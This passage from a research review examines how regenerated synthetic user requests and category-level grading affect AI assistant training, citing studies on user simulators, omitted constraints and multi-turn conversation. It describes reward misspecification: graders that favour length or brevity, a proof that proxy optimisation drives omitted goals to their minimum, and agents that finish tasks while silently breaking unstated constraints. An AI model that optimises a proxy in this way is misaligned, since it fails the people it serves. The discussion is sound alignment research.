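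The experiment also can't fully separate the effects of the descriptor and the generator. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that extracting goals can strip out context, and suggest that simulators might do better with it. But UserLM-8b received the same kind of goals and came much closer to real users' communication style, so much of the difference in style probably comes from generators' training as assistants. Naous and colleagues found the same in opening messages. On a measure of how rarely these messages repeat each other's words, real users scored 94.0%, UserLM-8b 94.6% and GPT-4o 74.4%. They also report that better assistants were worse at simulating users.

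Using several generators helps only a little, because most of them behave alike. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the coding score from 0.246 to 0.226. A more detailed descriptor has drawbacks too. In early tests by Naous and colleagues, a simulator given every detail of the user's messages just repeated them, so the team settled on general goals.

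Some of the measured gap may come from the choice of assistant rather than from simulation. The real users talked to ChatGPT, while the simulators talked to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The comparison between real users doesn't include this difference. The size of the gap also depends on what is compared. GPT-5.4's score on coding fell to 0.054 when the comparison used the raw text of the conversations instead of the descriptions. Mehri and colleagues attribute this to shared topics and vocabulary, which seems likely because each simulator received the real user's goal. They did not test whether the gap makes a trained assistant worse.

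### Synthetic and real search queries

Studies of search systems compare synthetic and real queries more simply, and their results are easier to interpret. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a chatbot that answers students' questions from the web pages and documents of a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's Gemini Notebook to generate 1,851 questions from the documents, and asked students what questions they had recently needed answered. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students.

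| | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different source pages | 165 | 53 |
| Share of questions on the three most common pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions with no single page that answers them | 0% | 49% |

A synthetic question might ask which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, whereas students wrote things like "Session end date?" or "Timetable?". A quarter of the real questions with a source page led to the academic calendar, a category with no synthetic questions. Generating more synthetic questions wouldn't have filled this gap, because a random sample of 165 already covered 93% of the categories in the full set, and the rest mostly added documents within those categories.

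The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to users' needs. Nearly half of the students' questions depended on personal circumstances or live data, or were too ambiguous to match to one page. A generator that starts from a document can only write questions that the document answers, so such questions drop out completely. Using synthetic questions also affected which search method looked best. The method that did best on synthetic questions had the right page in its top five results 90% of the time, but only 53% of the time for real questions, compared with 55% for a faster method.

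Kucia and Gawlik note that people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot, and that their study used one generator with its default settings. The generator also worked from documents, without any information about students' questions. Descriptors of real questions would at least have indicated that many students ask about timetables.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, avoided the survey problem by using search logs from the Danish national encyclopedia. They examined how often a search needs help from a language model, for example to write a hypothetical answer and look for articles that resemble it. Based on synthetic queries, over 90% of searches appeared to need such help, but only 27.8% of real searches did.

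These two percentages are probably not measured in the same way. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which an ordinary search found nothing. By that measure, the paper's other figures imply that roughly 40% of synthetic keyword queries would need help. The language model's benefit is a fairer comparison, since it raised the share of searches that found something by 14.2 percentage points for real queries and 32.9 points for synthetic keyword queries.

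The keyword queries are a useful test because a model had rewritten them as short keyword phrases, the form that real searches usually take. They still differed from real queries in what they required from the search system. Real users tended to name a topic, such as "human anatomy", while the synthetic queries strung together descriptive terms, as in "impressionism French painting 19th-century style".

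*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found that synthetic questions were generally more specific and technical than human ones in three of four collections. The exception was SQuAD, whose human questions ask for very specific facts from a text.

Search queries only partly resemble chat requests. People would rather not type much in either case, and the short turns in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* suggest that brevity carries over to chat. Students' questions to a university chatbot are also simple chat requests, and "Timetable?" relies on context as many longer messages do. But a general assistant has no fixed set of pages, so the concentration on a few sources has no exact equivalent. Search users also rarely paste in a draft or explain that two emails went unanswered. The tenant's message is long for a search query, and most of the detail it could lose is of a kind these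 studies hardly contain.

### How varied real users are

The evidence is mixed on whether real users are more diverse than those a model invents. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity as the average distance between embeddings of the facts that a model had inferred about each user. WildChat users scored 0.656, within the range of three synthetic data sets (0.649, 0.689 and 0.706). The researchers explain that many WildChat users are alike, such as the large group who only discuss coding, and that others used the chatbot too little to reveal much. A subset of 5,000 real users scored 0.737, higher than any of the synthetic sets, but the researchers had filtered the users and sampled them for diversity.

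The pattern is similar for individual requests. Naous and colleagues removed about a fifth of 478,498 English WildChat conversations as near-duplicates. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), WildChat and the synthetic instruction set WebR-Pro both scored 0.93 on embedding diversity, and another synthetic set scored 0.92.

Other comparisons favour real data. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a model rewrote each item in a real data set to remove toxic content, and the result was slightly more diverse than the original. Conversations that a model wrote from scratch were much less diverse and formed dense clusters. Diversity therefore depends a good deal on the method of generation, and a developer can probably make regenerated requests as varied as real ones.

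More variety isn't necessarily an improvement, though. One flaw of the synthetic questions in the Warsaw study was that they were spread more evenly over topics than the students' questions. Real users repeat each other because many of them need the same thing, such as the date exams end.

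## Whether models can infer what was left out

Losing constraints in abstraction might be harmless if a capable model can infer them. The tenant never said to keep the shortened email in English, retain the landlord's name or avoid inventing facts about the boiler, but any current assistant would do all three. If models could infer the rest of what the tenant needed as easily, a descriptor would have to record very little.

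Whether a model can infer a missing condition depends on how many people share it. A shared default is something nearly everyone making a certain kind of request would want, such as a reply in the same language. A model can learn it from other people's requests and apply it knowing only the kind of request. A situation-specific constraint varies among people making the same kind of request, so the model also needs evidence about the person asking.

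Suppose a share p of the people whose requests share a descriptor want one thing and the rest want the opposite. A model that sees only the descriptor and has to choose can satisfy at most the larger of p and 1 − p, however capable it is. It can satisfy 99% of people if 99% want their email back in the same language, but only 55% if 55% want a friendly tone.

Cues raise this limit by letting a model apply general knowledge to a specific case. A model has probably learned that tenants who hope to renew their lease avoid arguing with their landlords, but it can apply this only if its input includes the remark about the lease, which a short descriptor omits.

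The same condition can be a default in one setting and situation-specific in another. Few people who ask a general chatbot to edit a letter want it to cite housing law, but most users of a tenants' advice service might. A descriptor written for a narrow group can therefore safely leave out more.

### Requirements that many users share

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. It studied prompts that a developer writes once for an application and the model then follows for every user. The three tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions.

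For each task, the researchers collected 20 plausible requirements, 60 in all. Some came from prompts published by developers. A language model proposed the others by brainstorming what could go wrong or by examining smaller models' answers. The researchers kept these only if at least one of three human annotators considered them important.

Each prompt omitted 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A short program or a language model then checked each response against each requirement. A human annotator agreed with 95.6% of a sample of 1,095 verdicts from the language model.

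The models tested were GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3. A model counted as having guessed an omitted requirement if at least 98% of its responses met it anyway, which happened in 41.1% of cases. This rate varied a lot by type of requirement. However, omitting a requirement from the prompt reduced the share of responses that met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

| Type of requirement | Guessed when omitted |
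|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every response | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Found in developers' own prompts | 65.2% |
| Proposed by brainstorming | 40.0% |
| Proposed after examining answers | 21.5% |

The format figure is based on only five requirements, such as avoiding special characters. The conditional requirements are more relevant to the tenant. One was to warn the user about weather that might affect activities on their travel dates. The language model checking the responses passed them whenever such a requirement didn't apply, so the 22.9% figure is, if anything, too high. All the omissions were in the developer's prompt. The users' messages were intact, so the model could use any travel dates they contained.

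These results partly support the objection. Models guessed nearly two thirds of the requirements that developers had chosen to write down, and they met requirements less reliably when the prompt listed many of them. When each requirement was the only one in the prompt, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met it 98.7% of the time on average. When the prompt listed 19, the figure was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. With Llama 3.3, an automatic search for which requirements to state raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. A longer descriptor is therefore not always better, and a designer can often leave out shared defaults.

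Models were less consistent at meeting requirements they had to guess, though. Their accuracy varied more than twice as much between prompts as it did for stated requirements. When Yang and colleagues compared older and newer versions of the same model, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim, unless the prompt asked for it. A developer who relies on a model to fill in omitted requirements may therefore get different results after an update.

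The models tested are long out of date, and current ones would probably guess more of the missing requirements. Even among these models, o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, guessed about a fifth more than Llama 3.3. The rate also depends heavily on which requirements are listed. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, the models guessed only 25.1% of them.

The researchers had also removed requirements they considered too specific, such as one for a product description to explain how the product improved karaoke for a particular age group. This makes sense in a study of prompts that serve many users, but it excludes the kind of constraint the tenant has. The 41.1% mostly measures how well models guess shared defaults.

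### Questions stripped of their particulars

Models do much worse when a request loses the details that set it apart. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, language models that search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations.

In a study of what people leave out of their requests, three junior researchers put their own questions to an AI agent for two weeks and reworded any question whose answer fell short. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information that was missing from the first. The researchers added limits of scope, such as a time period or a population, in 45% of these cases, more precise terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

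GPT-5.4 mini then removed these kinds of detail from existing research questions, first separately and then together. For the most heavily stripped version, it was told to remove "all the important details" and replace names with generic descriptions, which is close to what a model does when it writes a task descriptor. Three agents answered both versions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it served the full question. The table also shows whether agents given the stripped questions asked the user for the missing information, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing a gap.

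| Question set | Agent | Score, full question | Score, stripped question | Asked | Assumed | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.791 | 0.294 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.610 | 0.215 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi | 0.840 | 0.334 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.477 | 0.308 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
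| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.524 | 0.377 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi | 0.438 | 0.207 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.457 | 0.258 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.391 | 0.214 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi | 0.431 | 0.259 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Scores fell by a quarter to two thirds. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms also lowered most scores, while removing preferences usually made little difference. Agents that asked a question got no answer, which probably lowered their scores, so part of GPT-5.4's drop may come from sensibly asking questions.

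Stating an assumption didn't help much. In three of the four kinds of stripped question, agents that stated one lost more than agents that didn't notice anything missing. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because agents noticed only the more serious gaps.

Stripping the questions didn't significantly change the share of citations that supported the claims attached to them. The agents' reports were still well referenced, but they answered a different question. Fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and more had no visible source, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the agents were falling back on what they had learned in training.

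Two of the medical questions show why some omissions matter more than others. One asked about inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The other asked how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. When they removed the severity, the answer still discussed moderate and severe cases and kept its full score, presumably because most of the literature on the drug concerns those patients. Omitting the tonsillectomy mattered more because it was specific to the person asking and nothing else in the question pointed to it, whereas the severity was close to a shared default.

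No reader could have guessed the tonsillectomy, so the lower score measures how much a good answer depended on that missing detail, not a fault in the agent's reasoning. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, but a stronger one would have had no better way to learn about the operation.

### Models that can look for evidence

The strongest models recover a good deal of what was left out when the evidence is available. *FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts models in the role of an engineer sent by a supplier to work inside a customer's organisation. Each of the 95 tasks takes place in a simulated company, with documents, data and staff who answer questions from a script. A score of 0 means the customer's business is no better off, and 1 means it has gained as much as it would from an expert's solution. Taking up the staff's time lowers the score.

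In one scenario, a vice president at a drilling company wants a daily summary email and a chat box for questions about the wells. He says the system for recording the causes of downtime is outside the project. But the problem is in that system, which wrongly attributes some of the delays to a contractor. The resulting disputes hold up a payment to the company every month. An engineer who built exactly what he asked for would not improve the company's results.

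The researchers ran 20 of the tasks with different amounts of information in the instructions. With every rule and constraint stated, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored between 0.73 and 0.82. When they had to find the constraints themselves, they scored between 0.39 and 0.62, an average fall of 0.28. Much of the fall came from the penalty for asking more questions. Replacing a correct statement of the problem with the customer's own, sometimes misguided, request lowered scores by another 0.04, which is within the margin of error.

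A model that followed requests literally would have scored at most 0.2 on nearly every task, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.55 on the 20 tasks where it started with only the customer's request. The best models therefore went well beyond the literal request, by reading documents and questioning people. Across all 95 tasks, they obtained 72–85% of the key facts that the staff held. A generator that works from a task descriptor has no documents to read and nobody to question.

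Models don't always look for what a request leaves out. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests models in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone, each with unstated requirements that a model could discover by checking the phone. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's pair of earbuds to listen to a podcast. The model should switch the sound to mono, so that each person hears all of it, and correct a balance setting that favours the right ear. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. Models often failed because they acted without checking the phone first.

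The researchers made the test hard on purpose, reworking scenarios until a model failed and discarding any that every model passed. Newer models did not always do better, since GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%.

A model can also miss a cue that is already in the conversation. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes a case in which Grok 4.5 recalled that the user had a cat and that lilies are poisonous to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to them. Sometimes prompting alone gets a model to use such cues. *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) reports that in everyday conversations most of what a correct reply must contain is implicit in the context. Four leading models improved mainly on these implicit requirements when the paper's method had them work through questions specific to the request before answering.

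When neither the request nor the surroundings reveal a constraint, a model can finish the task and break the constraint with no visible sign of trouble. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 on 48 computer tasks, with different parts of the instructions missing or unclear.

| Instructions | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
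| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers deleted the rules, left the forbidden tools available and then scored the models against the deleted rules. The contrast between the last two rows is more informative. A missing goal usually stopped the work, so someone would notice it, but the completion rate was unchanged when a constraint was missing, and the models rarely asked about it. A grader that checked only whether the task was done would have scored the complete and constraint-free versions the same.

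### Needs that come out over several turns

Users also reveal constraints gradually. The tenant, for example, might reply that the first draft sounds too friendly. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested how models cope with this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a user simulator reveal at most one piece per turn.

One of the original instructions is an arithmetic problem in which Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. If a model answers before the user mentions the melting, it calculates the time as if no snowballs melt.

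Models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction one piece at a time than when they received it whole. This average covers 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Splitting the instruction accounts for little of the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces at once as a list.

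The researchers ran each conversation ten times to measure a model's best performance separately from how much its results varied. The best results fell by only 16% on average, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models tended to attempt a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and keep them when the user's later messages suggested otherwise. Repeating everything the user had said so far at each turn helped a little. For GPT-4o, it raised the average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when the model received the complete instruction.

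*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, using four of the tasks and putting the pieces in a more natural order. The average score fell from 94.7 to 60.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and from 92.7 to 48.5 for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2's separate task scores in the paper give a starting average nearer 91. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models also fully solved tasks less often when they had to work out a task's final form from a changing dialogue than when they received it in one message.

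These conversations are artificial, and it is hard to know which way that biases the results. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse, because their simulated user always supplies all the necessary information eventually. But Liu and colleagues point out that the simulated user doesn't correct the model's wrong assumptions, as an annoyed tenant probably would.

Liu and colleagues argue that when a user leaves out a constraint, the conversation contains no information about it, so the model falls back on what an average user would want. On their account, making the model larger only gives it a more accurate picture of the average user. This explanation fits bare task descriptors well.

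However, that explanation fits the paper's own experiment poorly, because the user has revealed every piece by the end of each full conversation. The paper's remedy recovered much of the lost performance. A second model, following a short list of general guidelines, rewrote the conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5 to 72.6. The rewriting model had the same transcript and no extra facts about the task, so the original failure came largely from not using information that was already there. Better training or prompting might fix that, but neither can recover a fact that the model never received.

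A better version of the objection is that abstraction removes details only from the training data. Once the assistant is in use, it reads the tenant's own message, including the lease and the unanswered emails, and if it is good at using cues, it can still write the right email. This holds only if training on regenerated requests leaves that skill intact. The experiments here can't confirm that it does, because they tested finished models and didn't vary the requests used to train them.

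## Whether training on regenerated requests teaches the category instead of the need

A model could lose some of its skill with cues if training never rewards that skill. The argument that regenerated requests have this effect has five premises:

1. Task descriptors omit cues to what users need.
2. Regenerated requests contain the generator's cues in place of the users' own.
3. The grader sees only the descriptor, so it scores a response by how well it fits the category.
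4. Training strengthens whatever the grader rewards.
5. The model keeps the resulting habits when it answers real requests.

If all five hold, the finished assistant would write the tenant a competent short email but ignore the lease, even though the tenant's message mentions it.

There is good evidence that short descriptors, such as CodecLM's use case and skills, omit cues. The generator then has to invent some, but invented cues don't always mislead. In the earlier example of 100 tenants, a model trained on requests that exaggerate the link between lease and tone would still pick the right tone for 80 of the real tenants, though it would get no practice at recognising the other 20. A model trained on requests without the link would be right for only about 50. The harm therefore depends on whether the generator exaggerates a real link or leaves it out.

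### What the grader sees

Few published pipelines exactly fit the premise about the grader. In CodecLM, the model that scored the answers read the regenerated request. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a method in which the category influences the grading without replacing the request. A classifier gives each prompt a task label, which determines part of the instructions for writing the scoring criteria, but the model that writes the criteria also reads the prompt. The judge then reads the user's question, the response and one criterion at a time, and answers "yes", "part" or "no".

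A grader like this could reward a response for using the details of a regenerated request, such as the project sponsor who reads everything on her phone. It couldn't check whether the response met the original tenant's need, because the pipeline has discarded the tenant's message. A safer, weaker premise is therefore that the grader can reward only the use of cues that the generator wrote. This premise supports the argument less, since practice on invented cues may well teach a model to use real ones.

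In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) came close to isolating the effect of grading. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions, keeping the questions the same and changing how a judge graded the responses. In one version, the judge applied the same generic criteria to every question, such as whether the response was concise and contained correct information. In others, it used between 7 and 20 criteria that a stronger model had written for that question after reading a reference answer.

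Training with the generic criteria produced a model that scored worse on clinical conversations graded against physician-written criteria. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to requirements of individual prompts that a generic list misses. One training question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the imbalance too fast is risky. The criteria for this question require the lower dose. With only a generic criterion about correct information, the judge would have to recognize on its own that the higher dose is wrong.

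The generic criteria also all had equal weight, which might have contributed to the poor result. That probably isn't the main explanation, since removing the importance labels from the question-specific criteria did no harm in a separate test (38.8% without them, 37.2% with them).

The question alone seems to provide much of the benefit of specific criteria. In another experiment, the researchers compared several grading methods using 3,500 training prompts.

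| How the judge scored answers in training | Final score on clinical conversations |
|---|---|
| One overall rating | 23.9% |
| One overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Specific criteria that a model wrote from the question | 32.0% |
| Specific criteria that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Specific criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |

A developer who replaced category grading with criteria written for each regenerated request might therefore gain a good deal. The result transfers less well to the tenant's case, because an expert can write down the answer to a medical question, but the best email depends on facts about one landlord. Also, the judge could read the question in every version, so none of them was strictly category grading.

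Requests and grading can thus go wrong separately, and the combinations have different effects on what a model has a reason to learn.

| | Grader knows the need | Grader knows only the category |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests | Using the user's cues earns reward | Cues are present, but using them earns nothing |
| Regenerated requests | Using the generator's cues earns reward | Cues are invented, and using them earns nothing |

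The only need behind a regenerated request is one that somebody made up along with it. Moving down the table changes what the model trains on, and moving to the right removes the reason for the training.

### Four needs behind one category

A version of the earlier example shows how large the effect of grading could be. In it, four needs are equally common among people who ask for a shorter email: a strict length limit, a busy reader, a tactful tone and a written record. A very short email serves people with a length limit or a busy reader. A somewhat longer one, still shorter than the draft, serves everyone except those with a length limit.

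As before, three quarters of requests contain a cue that makes the need plain. A model that reads the cues can write the right kind of email for all of these people. If it writes the fuller email for the rest, it serves

0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 75% = 93.75%.

The table compares this model with simpler ones. Its last column shows how often each model writes the very short email, which a grader checking only for brevity would reward.

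| What the model does | People served | Very short emails |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes the very short email | 50% | 100% |
| Always writes the fuller email | 75% | 0% |
| Reads cues, otherwise writes the very short email | 87.5% | At most 62.5% |
| Reads cues, otherwise writes the fuller email | 93.75% | At most 37.5% |

The descriptor "editing: shorten an email" mentions only brevity. A grader that rewards brevity would score the model that serves the fewest people highest, and would push a model that responds to cues towards ignoring them.

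Better grading criteria for the category would help only partly. If the grader also rewarded keeping the email's important facts, it might score the fuller version higher and raise the share of people served to 75%. But if the score S(d, y) depends only on the descriptor d and the response y, the same kind of response scores highest for every request with that descriptor. A model therefore gets no higher score for distinguishing a sender who has a length limit from one who is preparing for a dispute.

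Regenerated requests don't impose this ceiling by themselves. In the earlier illustration, the need was plain in only 30% of the generated requests. If those requests contain realistic cues and the grader rewards the model for using them, the model may still learn to read such cues and serve 93.75% of real people, though it has fewer examples to learn from. Most of the harm in this example comes from the grading.

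The numbers are invented to make the conflict visible. If a very short email served all four needs, grading for brevity would cost nothing.

### When a goal leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about incomplete goals. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and the state s lists how much there is of each. The person's utility U(s) strictly increases with every attribute. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, and C also strictly increases with every attribute, so the attributes compete for shared resources. A machine maximises a proxy for U that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

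The first theorem concerns a machine that settles on some final state s\*. Every attribute k that the proxy leaves out then ends at its minimum:

s\*ₖ = bₖ.

To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy score, so it could not have finished optimizing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need a further condition to show that the person ends up worse off than before. For any utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which roughly means that moving too far in any direction makes the state either impossible or undesirable. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any such proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Since u can be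 any level, utility can fall without limit.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. A balanced system could have 5 units of each, for a utility of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, it is highest with about 7.1 units of each and none of the other two. Compared with the balanced system, the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, but utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

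For the tenant's email, the shared resource is words. Courtesy and the dates of earlier messages both add words, so a grader that rewards brevity pushes the model to cut them. Writing in the same language as the draft adds none, so nothing pushes the model to stop doing it. The result therefore helps identify the dangerous omissions, which are the needs that compete with what the grader rewards.

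The other assumptions fit less well. More courtesy does not always make an email better. The tenant might lose the lease over a bad email, but the damage has a limit. The model assumes one person with one set of preferences, whereas an assistant serves many people who want different things. Developers also stop training long before the assistant reaches the highest possible score, and they often penalise it for moving too far from where it started.

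Stopping early matters because an incomplete goal can help at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in the proxy also improve utility if the proxy covers the attributes that matter most at the starting point and the machine does not waste resources. A little training for brevity could help a model that rambles, but a lot would strip out everything else. The theorem can't show when further training would start to make a language model worse.

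### How closely training follows the grader

Training strengthens what the grader rewards partly by definition, since reinforcement learning is designed to raise scores, but the parts of a reward don't all improve together. In an experiment from *Autorubric* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-curated criteria each. Its average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet even though the reward included them. Including a requirement in the reward may therefore not be enough to teach it if other requirements are easier to meet. The breakdown by type is exploratory because it sorts the criteria by keyword.

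Graders can also reward things that nobody asked for. In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) note that judges often score longer answers higher, so answers may keep getting longer during training. Their synthetic requests made this worse because they tended to be more complex than real ones and to draw longer answers from the start. The researchers corrected for this by combining the reward with length, so that the shorter answer won when two scores were close. Without such a correction, a grader of this kind would push the tenant's assistant towards longer answers, although the descriptor specifies brevity. The model therefore learns what the grader rewards, which may be neither the category nor the need.

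### Assistants trained with different simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the whole argument in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, varying only the user simulator each copy talked to.

The researchers first had a language model summarise the user's high-level goal in each of many WildChat conversations. The simulator received one of these summaries and held a conversation of up to five turns with the assistant, which never saw the summary. Two judge models then read the summary and the whole conversation and scored the assistant from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores was the reward.

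In the simplest version, a general-purpose model played the user and wrote the opening message from a descriptor, which makes that message a regenerated request. In a second version, the conversation began with the real user's first message, and the same model wrote the later user messages. A third version added personas, such as an impatient user or one who makes frequent typing errors. The most realistic simulator also started from the real first message, but the researchers had fine-tuned it on WildChat users' messages. All four simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model.

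Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people to compare the untrained assistant with two of the trained ones. Each participant chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, answered a few questions about it, such as who the audience was, and then wrote at least five messages. Two assistants answered each message side by side, and the participant picked the better answer.

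| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with simulator fine-tuned on real users, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator made no detectable difference to what people preferred. The argument predicts that training on regenerated requests makes an assistant less useful. The interval includes both a small loss and a modest gain, so the study found no detectable benefit but did not show the predicted harm.

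Participants' explanations suggest what the two assistants had learned. They often liked the role-play-trained assistant for its complete drafts and tidy structure, but found it stiff and too fond of bullet points. They described the other as more personal and more aware of context, though sometimes too long when they wanted something brief. An assistant that had learned what a blog post looks like would probably write complete, well-structured drafts that could belong to anyone. However, the explanations are examples, and the researchers did not count how often each complaint came up.

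#### Results on real users' tasks

The researchers also used WildBench, 1,024 WildChat conversations held out of training. The assistant writes the last response in each conversation, and three judge models vote on whether it meets each item on a checklist. Each conversation has its own checklist, with 11.4 items on average. An assistant wins a comparison if it meets more items than its opponent. The table also includes an assistant trained on single responses to real conversations, without a simulator.

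| Opening message in training | Later user messages | Win rate against untrained | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | – | 51.1% |
| Regenerated from goal | Role-playing model | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Real | Role-playing model | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Real | Role-playing model with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Real | Model fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Real | Real | 67.9% | 61.0% |

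The most direct evidence on regenerated requests comes from the two assistants that trained with the plain role-playing model, because their training differed only in the opening message. The one that trained on real openings won 55.2% of their direct comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the figure was 53.1%, with the same margin. So regenerating the opening request made the assistant slightly worse. Most of the improvement from the simplest simulator to the best came from the messages after the opening.

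Even this comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the requests from the effect of the grading. The judges used the same instructions in both cases, but they read the whole conversation, so when it began with a real message, they could also see the user's own cues and reward the assistant for using them. For example, if a real message mentioned a lease that the goal summary had left out, only the judges who read that message would know about the lease.

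The difference between the assistants trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the simplest role-playing one was largest in creative writing (12.9 percentage points), role-playing (11.8) and editing (10.2). It was not statistically significant in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that this is because tasks in those two areas tend to have a correct answer, so success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user. That fits the four-needs example, where the harm occurs because one category covers people who need different responses. If everyone who asks for the solution to an equation needs the same solution, grouping their requests under one descriptor hides fewer differences in need.

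Using a more capable role-playing model did not solve the problem. The researchers replaced the persona-prompted model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of checklist items, not a significant improvement on the 57.7% achieved with the original model. When the simulators were instead fine-tuned on real users, increasing their size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of items met from 60.7% to 64.8%. The researchers think a stronger general-purpose model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users more closely.

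#### Whether the habits carry over

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The judges scored these conversations too, this time on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with simplest role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
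| Fine-tuned on different real users | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

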